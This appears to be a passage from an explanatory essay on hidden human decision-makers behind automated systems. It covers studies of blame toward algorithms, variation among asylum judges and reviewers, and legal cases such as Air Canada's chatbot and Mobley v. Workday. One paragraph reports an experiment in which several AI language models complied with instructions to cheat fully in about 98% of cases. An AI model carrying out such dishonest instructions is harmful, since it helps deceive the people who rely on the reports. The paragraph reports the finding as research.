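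The effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.42. This measure gives the difference between two averages in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Participants also thought the algorithm was less prejudiced than the specialist. When the researchers controlled for this, the difference in outrage was no longer statistically significant.

The difference was not significant among the first 240 participants, so the researchers registered a plan to recruit more, and it became significant in the larger sample. Five replications also found less outrage at algorithms, with effect sizes from 0.26 to 0.80. The 0.26 came from the largest sample, 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population, and the 0.80 came from a sample of 122, so the true effect is probably small to medium.

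The difference persisted among 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms, with an effect of 0.34, and it was larger among those who said they knew more about AI.

It is less clear that a company escapes anger by using an algorithm. Bigman and colleagues measured 458 participants' outrage at a company before and after revealing that it had discriminated. Beforehand, participants were already more outraged at a company that screened applicants with an algorithm (24 out of 100) than at one that used a person (11). The discrimination then raised outrage less at the company with the algorithm, but the two finished at similar levels, with 65 for the algorithm and 60 for the person, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a different study, participants judged two discriminating companies side by side and were slightly less negative about the one that used an algorithm (54 against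 60).

The effect was larger for legal liability. Bigman and colleagues asked 225 men whether a company was liable for intentional discrimination, and agreement averaged 49 out of 100 when an algorithm had rated the applicants and 67 when a person had (d = 0.61). The question was about intent, and it is reasonable to think an algorithm has no hostile intentions towards women. Bigman and colleagues don't call the difference in outrage irrational either. But with faux automation, the same reasoning would lead people to the wrong conclusion, because the hidden person making the decision may well be prejudiced.

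One of the studies comes closer to revealing a hidden person. Some participants learned that the algorithm's programmers worked for a company run by men and known for its hostility to women. Their outrage averaged 5.83 out of 7, almost the same as for a human recruiter (5.85) and higher than for an algorithm with no such description (5.52). When the programmers' company was run by women and known for treating them well, outrage fell to 4.96. So outrage can rise or fall depending on what people learn about those behind a system. The programmers did not decide individual cases, though, and a hidden reviewer who did might provoke a stronger reaction.

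#### Escaping punishment

Feier and colleagues ran an experiment with real money at a German university. Each of 149 participants solved ten visual puzzles and then chose whether a third person's payment would depend on their own answers or on those from another source. That source was another participant for 76 of them and an algorithm as accurate as the participants for the other 73. One answer, picked at random, decided whether the third person received extra money.

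Each participant also stated how much they would reward or punish the person whose choice affected them in each possible situation, by adding or removing up to €4. When the answer was wrong, people who had relied on their own work received an extra €0.85 on average, while people who had delegated to the algorithm received €1.30, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.041). In the group that could delegate to another participant, people received €0.73 after their own failure and €0.83 after the other participant's, which was not a significant difference. After correct answers, delegating made no significant difference in either group.

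This is weak evidence that machines help people escape punishment. Even after failures, participants gave small rewards on average, so "less punishment" here means a slightly larger reward. Feier and colleagues give no effect size, but their p-value implies one of about 0.24, relative to the variation in each person's two responses. The €0.44 advantage of delegating to an algorithm was significant and the €0.10 advantage of delegating to a person was not, but they did not test whether the first was larger than the second, so these results do not establish a difference between the groups.

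Participants also did not seem to expect an advantage from delegating to an algorithm rather than a person. Of those who could delegate to an algorithm, 56% did, compared with 46% of those who could delegate to a person, and that difference could easily be due to chance. In both groups, people who expected to have made more mistakes were more likely to delegate.

Other results are mixed. Feier and colleagues cite an experiment by Strobel and Kirchkamp in which people divided money with either a human or a machine partner. Participants' sense of responsibility and guilt did not differ significantly between the two. They also cite research in which observers put less blame on people who monitored an AI than on people who worked without one. This finding runs against the worry about moral crumple zones, where the nearest person takes too much of the blame. A hidden reviewer differs from both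 situations because observers don't know there is anyone to blame.

#### Dishonesty when people delegate

Machines may also affect how the people who use them behave. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes experiments in which participants rolled a die in private and earned one US cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. In the first study, with 597 participants, some reported their own rolls and others told a machine how to report for them.

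The less explicit the instructions had to be, the more people cheated:

- About 95% were honest when they reported their own rolls.
- About 75% were honest when they had to tell the machine exactly which number to report for each roll.
- About 50% were honest when they chose a set of examples for the machine to learn from.
- About 15% were honest when they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

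Overall, the odds of honesty were about 13 times as high among people who reported for themselves or wrote exact rules as among people who chose examples or set the dial. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the figures were very similar. Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions let people benefit from cheating without openly asking for it.

Vague instructions may matter more than the use of a machine. In a further study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine. Roughly a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, but there was no evidence that people asked the machine for more of it than the human (p = 0.12). This suggests that a manager could get a similar effect by giving human contractors a vague target, such as clearing the queue while keeping fraud low. This is an extrapolation, because no group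 used the dial to instruct people.

When told to cheat fully, human agents refused far more often than the AI models did, even though the humans earned more by obeying. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied about 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. Those models are now old, and they complied less with instructions to cheat when false reports were explicitly forbidden. The human refusals matter for faux automation because a hidden reviewer may be able to refuse an unfair instruction, but an outsider who doesn't know about the reviewer can't ask whether anyone objected or what happened to them if they did.

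*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people cooperated more when they delegated to machines in a game where a group has to avoid a shared loss. It also cites work by Cohn and colleagues, who found that people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine instead of another person. If that holds outside the laboratory, sellers might give more dishonest explanations to a marketplace that looks automated, which would make its reviewers' work harder.

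#### False claims about using AI

*AI-washing* (Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla, 2025) studied how customers react when they learn that a company has lied about using AI. 401 Americans were asked to imagine buying health insurance from a fictitious company, PWXL, which said either that it used AI or that it did not. Participants then imagined falling ill and finding that the insurance covered less than they expected. Finally, they learned whether the company had really used AI to calculate their coverage.

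| What the company said | What it did | Attitude to the company (1–7) | Willingness to renew (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It did not use AI | Did not use AI | 3.39 | 3.06 |
| It did not use AI | Used AI | 2.12 | 1.95 |
| It used AI | Used AI | 2.49 | 2.04 |
| It used AI | Did not use AI | 2.44 | 2.22 |

Falsely denying the use of AI gave participants much worse attitudes (an effect of 0.97) and made them much less willing to renew (0.78) than honestly denying it. They also felt more betrayed. Falsely claiming to use AI made no significant difference compared with honestly saying so.

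The second result is weak evidence that customers don't mind faux automation. Ratings were already low when the company honestly said that it used AI, so a lie had less room to lower them. The comparison also changes both whether the company used AI and whether it told the truth. For a company that relies on people, the honest alternative is to say that it doesn't use AI. Participants rated the company that honestly said this almost a full point higher than the one that falsely claimed to use AI (3.39 against 2.44). Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla did not include this comparison among their planned tests, but the gap is about three-quarters as large as the one for false denials.

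Even so, the gap might partly reflect a dislike of companies that advertise AI. Participants were also never told that a person had set the coverage. They learned only that the company had not used AI, which would be equally true of an insurer that looked up the amount in a printed table.

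## How much does the outcome depend on who judges?

Who judged a case matters if someone else might have judged it differently. Researchers can measure how often that happens when an office assigns similar cases at random. Suppose the marketplace sends each suspicious listing to whichever contractor is free next. Over several hundred cases, the contractors will all see about the same mixture of thieves and honest sellers. If one then suspends 60% of the accounts and another suspends 30%, the gap must come from the contractors or their working conditions, such as different training or longer shifts.

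Random assignment works here as it does in a medical trial, except that people are assigned a decider instead of a drug. Nobody has to know the right answer in any individual case, which helps where people dispute it.

### Asylum judges and disability examiners

The best-known figures come from US immigration courts, where Justice Department judges decide whether to grant asylum to people who fear persecution at home. The agency that runs these courts says it assigns cases at random within each court. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag examined about 140,000 decisions by 225 of the judges and 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers, who interview many applicants before a court becomes involved. They compared decision-makers in the same court or office who handled applicants from the same country. One judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombians, while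 another in the same court granted it to 88%. In one regional asylum office, officers' acceptance rates for Chinese applicants ranged from 0% to 68%.

GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reached a similar conclusion in 2008 after controlling for other factors that affect the outcome. In 14 of 19 courts, people who had applied for asylum on their own initiative were at least four times as likely to get it from the most generous judge as from the strictest. The same was true in 13 of the 19 for people who asked for asylum as a defence against deportation.

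The gaps between judges' asylum grant rates have persisted. TRAC, a non-profit group that analyses court records, reported in *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) that one San Francisco judge had granted asylum in 97.1% of cases over about six years, while another had granted it in 4.8%. In New York City, the highest rate was 92.4% and the lowest was 2.6%.

According to WNYC's *Seeking Asylum?*, earlier figures showed one judge in Newark granting asylum in just over 1% of cases and another in 84%, and the agency replied that each case is unique. That is true but doesn't explain the gap, because random assignment would spread the unusual cases across all the judges.

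A better objection is that the six-year figures cover a period in which the whole system changed. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports a national grant rate of over 50% early in President Biden's term, 32% at the end of it and 5.5% in June 2026. Of the 130 judges who decided cases throughout those years, three-quarters denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, and the increase averaged 33 percentage points. A judge who heard most of their cases in 2021 will therefore look more generous than one who heard most of them in 2025, even if they would have decided every case the same way. The published ranges probably exaggerate the personal differences between judges somewhat, and the fairest comparison is between judges who sat in the same court in the same months.

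The range of denial rates also tends to grow with the number of judges, because a larger group is more likely to include someone extreme. TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) makes this point about San Francisco, which had 50 judges with enough cases to count, and New York, which had 79. But the number of judges can't be the whole explanation, because El Paso and Tucson each had five such judges, and denial rates ran from 14.7% to 81.0% in El Paso but only from 55.6% to 71.7% in Tucson.

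A judge's career can be a poor guide to their decisions. *Refugee Roulette* found that judges who had worked in immigration enforcement granted asylum less often on average, but TRAC's *Judge Maria Lurye* (2026) describes a New York judge who does not fit that pattern. Lurye spent more than eight years as a lawyer for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that seeks to deport people. She denied only 7.3% of 756 claims, against 47.7% for her court, so someone who knew only her career would probably have guessed wrong. Over that many cases, chance would typically move an average judge's rate by about two percentage points. Her mix of cases may explain part of the gap, since 37% of the applicants were Chinese and about 95% had lawyers, but TRAC compares these shares only with national ones, not with those of other New York judges.

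Examiners decide claims for US disability benefits from a file, normally without meeting the applicant. In *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013) matched applications to the examiners who handled them. Assignment was close to random after accounting for some examiners specialising in particular conditions. An estimated 23% of applicants would have received benefits with a lenient examiner but not with a strict one.

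The draw had large consequences for that 23%. Maestas and colleagues estimate that those who received benefits would have been 28 percentage points more likely to have a job if they had not.

### Level noise and pattern noise

Differences in approval rates are only one way in which the outcome can depend on the decider. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, use "system noise" for all the unwanted variation between people who judge the same cases in the same organisation. They split it into two parts:

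system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Each term is a standard deviation, a measure of how far values typically lie from their average. The squares add because the two parts are uncorrelated.

Level noise is the variation in deciders' averages, so it is high when some people are generally strict and others are generally lenient. Pattern noise is the variation that remains after allowing for those averages. For example, a judge who is lenient in general may be severe with people who cheat the elderly, while a colleague with the same average is severe with drug dealers. Pattern noise also includes what Kahneman and colleagues call occasion noise, which occurs when the same person would decide the same case differently on another day because of tiredness, mood or the previous case.

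Their main example is an experiment in which 208 US federal judges set sentences for the same 16 invented cases. The average sentence was seven years. For a given case, the judges' sentences had a standard deviation of about 3.4 years, which is the system noise. Level noise and pattern noise were each about 2.4 years, and their squares add up to the square of the system noise (2.4² + 2.4² ≈ 3.4²). Knowing how severe each judge was on average would therefore have explained only half of the variance.

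Pattern noise can be large even when level noise is zero. Suppose half of the marketplace's cases involve bicycles and half involve phones. One contractor clears every bicycle seller and suspends every phone seller, and another does the reverse. Their overall suspension rates are both 50%, but the outcome of every case depends on which contractor reviews it.

### Finding the variation with a reviewer code

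Suppose a marketplace has ten reviewers who each decide 400 randomly assigned appeals against suspension. Together they approve 2,000 of 4,000, or 50%. A regulator who receives only that total can't tell whether the reviewers agree with one another. If the file also has a column with a reviewer code, the regulator can sort the appeals by reviewer and might find this:

| Reviewer code | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
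|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals approved | 35% | 38% | 42% | 46% | 49% | 51% | 54% | 58% | 62% | 65% |

The average is still 50%, but the standard deviation of the ten rates is 10 percentage points. Some of that spread is due to chance, because even identical reviewers would get slightly different cases. For a reviewer with an approval rate of *p* and *n* cases, the standard deviation due to chance is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 400, this is 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points.

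Chance and real differences add up in the same way as the two kinds of noise, so the regulator can subtract one from the other:

true spread = √(10² − 2.5²) = √93.75 ≈ 9.7 points

Almost all of the observed variation reflects real differences between the reviewers. If all ten had the same underlying tendency, chance would produce a spread above 4.4 points less than once in a thousand tries.

The estimated level noise is 9.7 points, and by the formula the system noise must be at least that large. But the estimate comes from only ten people. If the marketplace hired hundreds more in the same way, the spread among them could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 18 points.

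The calculation works equally well with codes in place of names, although TRAC publishes its figures under judges' names, a kind of profiling that France forbids. Each reviewer does have to keep the same code over time. If the marketplace issued new codes after every 40 cases, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 7.9 points, and reviewer A's 35% would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 400 cases under one code, 35% is six standard deviations below the average. A reviewer who spends forty seconds on each case gets through 400 in about four and a half hours.

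Approval rates for each code show level noise but can miss pattern noise. If the file records what kind of item each appeal concerned, the regulator can look for a reviewer who is hard on phones and easy on bicycles, but some quirks don't follow any recorded category. The marketplace could find those by giving all ten reviewers the same 50 files without telling them. Giving a reviewer some of the same files again a month later would help separate occasion noise from settled habits.

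Organisations that hold records of each person's decisions may not share them even with the people who made those decisions. Immigration judges could not compare their denial rates with their colleagues' until TRAC built a system for it in 2006. GAO reported that by 2008 the agency that runs the courts was itself using information about judges with unusually high or low grant rates.

### Does a strict reviewer make more mistakes?

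Reviewer A approves the fewest appeals, but this doesn't prove that A is the worst reviewer. Perhaps 65% of the suspended sellers were thieves, and only A reads the files properly.

The spread in approval rates sets a minimum on the number of mistakes. If 35% is the right approval rate for this mixture of cases, A may have made no errors, but J, who approved 65%, must have wrongly approved at least 30 appeals in every 100. If 50% is right, A must have wrongly refused at least 15 in every 100, and J must have wrongly approved at least as many. Whichever rate is right, the ten reviewers' approval rates differ from it by at least 8 points on average, so at least about 320 of the 4,000 decisions must be wrong, or slightly fewer after allowing for chance. This assumes that each appeal has one right answer. Where the rules leave room for judgment, either answer may be acceptable, but the seller's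 result still depends on which reviewer gets the appeal.

Finding out who is right takes evidence from outside the decisions. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) studies radiologists who looked for pneumonia on chest X-rays at US veterans' hospitals, using later medical records that revealed some of the cases they had missed. A patient's chance of being diagnosed with pneumonia rose from about 9% with a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to about 12% with one at the 90th. Radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also tended to miss more of it, even though a greater readiness to diagnose should by itself reduce missed cases. Chan and colleagues conclude that less skilled radiologists diagnose pneumonia more readily because they know that a missed case is dangerous. They estimate that differences in skill can explain 39% of the variation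 in diagnoses, and that training would do more good than making everyone follow the same diagnostic threshold.

That result supports a caution from Stephen Legomsky, an immigration-law scholar who replied to *Refugee Roulette*. According to WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, he accepted that the disparities were dramatic but warned against drastic responses. An agency could quickly eliminate level noise by ordering every judge to stay near the average rate, but accurate judges with unusual rates would then have to start making mistakes, and the pattern noise would remain.

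Assignment may also be less random than it looks. TRAC's *Asylum Success Varies Widely Across Immigration Judges* (2021) describes a judge whose denial rate rose from 27% to 82% after a move to a court for detained people. Since the judge was the same, most of the change probably came from the new caseload. A marketplace may likewise give its hardest cases to its most experienced reviewers, or send the night shift more listings from one country. The regulator should therefore ask how the queue works first, and then compare only reviewers who drew from the same queue in the same period. TRAC's *Judge Ubaid Ul-Haq* (2026) compares the judge's 81.3% denial rate on 107 claims in New York's court for detained people with that court's average of 60.9%, and warns that specialised caseloads may still account for part of the difference.

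### What deciders need to judge well

Comparing deciders can't reveal a fault they all share. If every contractor sees two photographs for forty seconds, all ten might suspend the same share of sellers and be wrong equally often. Immigration judges' denial rates must have become more alike by June 2026, because few judges can be far from the average when 94% of claims fail, but that doesn't make their decisions more accurate. To judge whether a group of deciders is competent, a forum also has to know the conditions in which they work.

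Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) studied those conditions at German banks in *Crediting Humans*, which covers consumer loans of up to about one million euros. They held a roundtable with 13 experts and then interviewed 19, ten of whom worked for lenders. The others included debt counsellors and people from the financial regulator and the credit-scoring company Schufa. The study did not measure whether the decisions were good, so it identifies conditions that plausibly matter without estimating how much each one does.

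A bank's software combines the applicant's finances with an outside credit score and shows the front-desk adviser a coloured light. Green means the adviser should generally approve the loan, and red means they should reject it. Yellow means the software has no clear recommendation, so the adviser passes the case to a risk analyst, who can consider other facts and decide largely independently of the software. Staff may also bypass the software in special circumstances.

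One adviser told Züger and colleagues about a man who had accepted a severance payment shortly before retirement. His pension would start in ten months and the payment easily covered the gap, but the software recorded him as having no income. Someone allowed to override the recommendation could see that he was a safe borrower. The same adviser also described colleagues in the credit department who turn down a business because another firm in its industry once defaulted. The researchers warn that freedom to decide doesn't guarantee better decisions. This freedom also creates pattern noise, because another analyst will remember different defaults.

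If ten contractors can only confirm what the software proposes, and the software assigns cases at random, their approval rates will vary by no more than about 2.5 points. A very small spread can therefore mean either that the reviewers are well trained and agree, or that they are rubber-stamping. A forum could tell which by checking how often the decisions under each reviewer code depart from the software's proposals. If they never do, the reviewers probably have no real influence.

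The power to depart is of little use to an analyst if the relevant facts never reach the file. Several people told Züger and colleagues that the application forms could not capture unusual circumstances, and one complained that online forms had no free-text field. At some banks an adviser can fill the gap by talking to the applicant, and one manager recalled letting staff process a home loan by hand for parents on parental leave. The bicycle seller had no such conversation, and the contractor never saw her receipt.

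The people making the decisions also need to understand the software. Some of the staff who worked with the banks' system every day called it AI. Managers explained that it followed fixed rules set by the bank's own management and did not learn from data. Züger and colleagues suspect that such misunderstandings affect how far people trust a recommendation. For example, an adviser may hesitate to contradict the software about the man with the severance payment if she thinks it has learned from millions of loans. Knowing that it applies a rule about income would help her see why it went wrong. The people interviewed said that experience helps too, because an analyst with ten years in the job knows where to look, but Züger and colleagues add that routine can turn into bias.

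Pay and blame can push a whole group of decision-makers in one direction. Züger and colleagues expect loan officers to take more risks if their bonuses depend on how much the bank lends than if they depend on accurate forecasts. They also suggest that staff who fear serious consequences for a single wrong decision will be less willing to contradict the software. Immigration judges have had reason to worry about their jobs. TRAC counts 279 who were fired or resigned in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, about 38% of those employed beforehand. Most of the judges who stayed denied more claims than before, but policies and caseloads changed in the same years, so nobody can tell from these figures how much fear contributed.

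Züger and colleagues do not list time per case as a factor, perhaps because a loan officer handles far fewer cases than a content moderator. TRAC considers it a likely influence on asylum decisions. The growing backlog pressed judges to work faster and left them less time for training and for discussing hard cases with colleagues, which TRAC suggests may have widened the differences between their decisions. It notes that disparity rose in other administrative courts after managers pressed for speed. The marketplace could test this by giving a random half of its reviewers two minutes a case instead of forty seconds. If that half agreed with one another more often about the same files, and fewer of their suspensions turned out to be wrong, the quota would be a cause of the inconsistency and the errors.

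## Who is answerable when people and a machine share a decision?

Suppose a regulator has traced the bicycle seller's suspension to the contractor and knows about the two photographs and the forty seconds. It still has to decide who must explain the suspension and put it right. The contractor pressed the button, but an outsourcing firm hired the contractor, the marketplace wrote the rules, and a software company may have supplied the program that found the weak match. Each can truthfully say the others had a part in it.

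### Many hands, crumple zones and accountability sinks

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on public officials. Like Bovens after him, Thompson preferred to judge each official by their own contribution. He rejected blaming only the person at the top or blaming everyone equally, and argued that officials are not excused because they have many colleagues.

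The British ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* shows how hard it can be to decide who is answerable. In March 1987 it left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, and 193 people died. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. The officer who should have checked them had gone to the bridge. The captain couldn't see the doors from there and assumed they were shut. Managers had turned down requests for a warning light. Prosecutors charged the company with manslaughter, but the case collapsed in 1990 because English law then required proof that one sufficiently senior person was personally guilty. Parliament changed the law in 2007 so that courts could consider how senior managers had organised the work.

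Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes a different failure, in which people agree too quickly on one person to blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's metaphor, a human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

The usual example is the 2018 crash in which Uber's self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone. They also found that Uber's software had repeatedly changed its classification of the object in the road, that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own computer was driving, and that it had cut the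 crew from two people to one. Vasquez had some power, because she could have watched the road, but Uber's choices also contributed to the crash and only Vasquez faced criminal charges.

Sometimes nobody takes the blame. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that hands a decision to a rule or procedure, so that the people who deal with the consequences cannot change the decision and the people who could change it never hear about the consequences. In his example, 440 ground squirrels arrived at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in 1999 without the right import papers, and airline staff put them through a shredder because that was the procedure. The staff had not made the policy, and whoever had made it probably never imagined this case. An email from "our system" has much the same effect on the bicycle seller if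 the help desk has no power to reopen her account.

### Two opposite defences

An organisation can try to avoid answering for a decision by saying that the system made it. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's real policy, on another page of the website, ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but would not pay the refund.

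Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, and mostly won. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It had failed in its duty to take reasonable care that its information was accurate, and Moffatt had lost money by reasonably relying on the chatbot. Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was compensation and the rest interest and fees.

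As Rivers recorded it, Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from any of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. That would have excused mistakes by its human staff as well. The phrase "separate legal entity" was Rivers's summary of what the airline's position amounted to, though commentators often report that Air Canada itself called the chatbot a separate entity, as Montgomery (2026) does in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*. The airline didn't explain why it should not be liable, and Rivers held that it was responsible for everything on its website, whether the words came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

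Rivers reached this result without learning how the chatbot worked, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about it. Moffatt got compensation, but nobody outside the airline learned whether an employee had written the wrong answer or whether anyone had checked it. The decision does not bind other courts, but it did find Air Canada liable.

Workday, which sells recruitment software, relies on the opposite defence, that people made the decisions. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform, and every employer rejected him. Mobley is Black and over forty, and has anxiety and depression. He alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday told HR Dive in June 2026 that its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that its customers keep "full control" of their hiring.

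Mobley suspected that software had rejected him, partly because of the timing. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m. That makes an automatic decision plausible but doesn't prove it, since a recruiter might have been working late or in another time zone.

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California first allowed part of *Mobley v. Workday* to proceed in July 2024. She had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true and decide whether they added up to a plausible claim. US discrimination law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a software company can be such an agent if employers hand over one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants.

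At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling them what it does. The lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination could succeed only if the employer knew about the screening. Lin concluded that apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination unless the law also covered the vendor as an agent.

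Lin also refused to treat software that rejects applicants differently from a person who reads their CVs and rejects them. Whether a vendor is the employer's agent depends on the function the employer has delegated to it. The maker of a spreadsheet isn't an agent just because an employer uses the spreadsheet to filter out people over forty, since the spreadsheet plays no part in choosing whom to hire. By the same logic, if a vendor secretly employed people to do the screening, an applicant could hold the vendor answerable without first proving whether a person or a program had rejected them.

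Lin dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had intended to discriminate. She left in place the claims of "disparate impact", meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants could join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the test for this as a "low bar". More than 15,000 people have since joined. On 22 June 2026 Lin mostly rejected another attempt by Workday to narrow the case. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software weeds people out by relying on signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in their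 employment history.

Workday had argued that its liability under California law depended on its customers' liability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin disagreed, because an agent is directly liable for its own part in the regulated activity. If the allegations prove true, Workday could therefore be liable for the screening even if no employer is. But none of these rulings decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

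Workday's latest filings emphasize the human role more. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November the company opposed a class action on behalf of potentially millions of applicants. Workday described itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that recruiters and managers at each employer choose whom to reject, so a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday had acted as an agent. It also asked Judge Lin to break up the age group, because for most of the people who joined "there is no evidence" that its AI features scored or ranked them. Workday says the plaintiffs reported the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

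If Workday is right about those numbers, most of the employers didn't use the disputed features, and many applicants may be blaming software for decisions that people made. Applicants can't check, because the employers and Workday hold the records. A record for each application showing whether a person, a program or both had rejected it would largely settle this. Without one, uncertainty about who decided helps the defendant, because people who can't show that the same tool affected them will find it harder to sue together.

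Montgomery regards the two defences as the same move, in which an institution chooses whichever account lets it disclaim the decision. The warning is fair, but Air Canada and Workday were in separate cases, and neither is known to have used both defences about the same decision. The defences also differ in who is left to answer for the decision. A chatbot cannot explain itself to a tribunal or pay a refund, so blaming it leaves nobody. If a recruiter really did read and reject an application, saying that a person decided directs the applicant to an employer that can be sued. The second defence may therefore be legitimate, but only if the person had a real choice.

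### Remote assistance for driverless cars

With driverless taxis, a machine and a person can both influence the same manoeuvre within seconds. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, described how this works in a 2024 post about its "fleet response" staff:

1. The car meets something it cannot interpret with enough confidence, such as traffic cones that might or might not close a lane. It sends a question to a remote worker, along with live views from its cameras and a three-dimensional picture of its surroundings.
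2. The worker answers the question. In harder cases the worker can ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path for it to follow. The worker does not steer or brake.
3. The car combines the answer with what its own sensors detect, and chooses how to move. Waymo says that the car does not rely on the worker's answer alone and stays in control throughout.

A remote worker can still determine what a driverless car does when software controls the wheels. In January 2024 a Waymo car in San Francisco went through a red light after a remote worker gave it a wrong instruction, and a moped rider who had started to cross braked and fell. The software could in principle have rejected the instruction but followed it.

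In February 2026 Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a US Senate committee that some of the company's remote workers were in the Philippines, and that they gave guidance but did not drive the cars. Waymo later wrote to Senator Edward Markey that about 70 remote workers were on duty worldwide at any time, around half of them in the Philippines, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is roughly one worker for every 43 cars, which supports Waymo's claim that nobody is continuously driving them. The ratio doesn't show how often a worker's answer changes what a car does. Cruise, a former competitor, said in 2023 that its cars were receiving remote help 2% to 4% of the time.

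Senators were concerned about whether overseas staff knew American roads, and whether a delayed or hacked connection could cause a crash. Those concerns are about who is trusted to make judgments. Settling who answers for a crash is simpler, because the law can make a company answerable without anyone identifying the worker. Texas treats the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic law. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Federal regulators require companies to report certain crashes, but an injured person generally has to seek compensation under ordinary state law on negligence or defective products. A court would then have to decide whether the software, the remote worker's answer or the company's training was at fault.

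The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 went further by dividing responsibility in advance. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

| Who | Role | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | The company that puts the vehicle forward for approval, typically its maker or software developer | Whether the vehicle keeps meeting the legal standard for driving itself |
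| Licensed no-user-in-charge operator | The company that runs journeys with nobody on board responsible for driving | Detecting problems during the journey and responding to them |
| User-in-charge | A person in the vehicle who can take over | Taking over when the car gives proper warning, but not how the car drives itself before that |

The user-in-charge rule addresses the problem Wagner raised about drivers who need many seconds to regain control. A user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, and keeps that immunity for a set period after the car asks them to take over. For compensation, an earlier British law makes the insurer pay the victim first and lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault. An injured pedestrian therefore doesn't have to find out whether the software or a remote worker made the mistake. Under the newer Act, a named individual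 at each company can be prosecuted if the company withholds or falsifies safety information, even if that person had nothing to do with the crash.

### When a signature means little

In Britain's scheme, naming a person is useful because the name comes with a defined duty. Without one, a name can create the false impression that someone has considered the case. In March 2023 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system at Cigna, a large American health insurer. Software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments Cigna considered acceptable for it. If the two did not match, the claim went to a Cigna doctor, who signed a refusal to pay on medical grounds.

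ProPublica found that the doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At forty seconds each, the bicycle contractor would have needed more than 3,300 hours. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that doctors signed the refusals in batches of 50 without opening the patients' files.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple way to match codes, did not use AI, and sped up payment for common, low-cost procedures. It also said nobody went without care, because the reviews took place after treatment. Patients could still receive an unexpected bill. Customers sued in California in 2023, and in 2025 a federal judge allowed part of their case to proceed. As with Workday, that ruling did not establish that the company had broken the law.

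Cigna's explanation makes the signatures harder to justify. If the process only matches codes, the people who decided which treatments belong on the list made the medical judgment. A patient who wants to challenge a refusal would learn more from those people's reasons than from the signing doctor's name.

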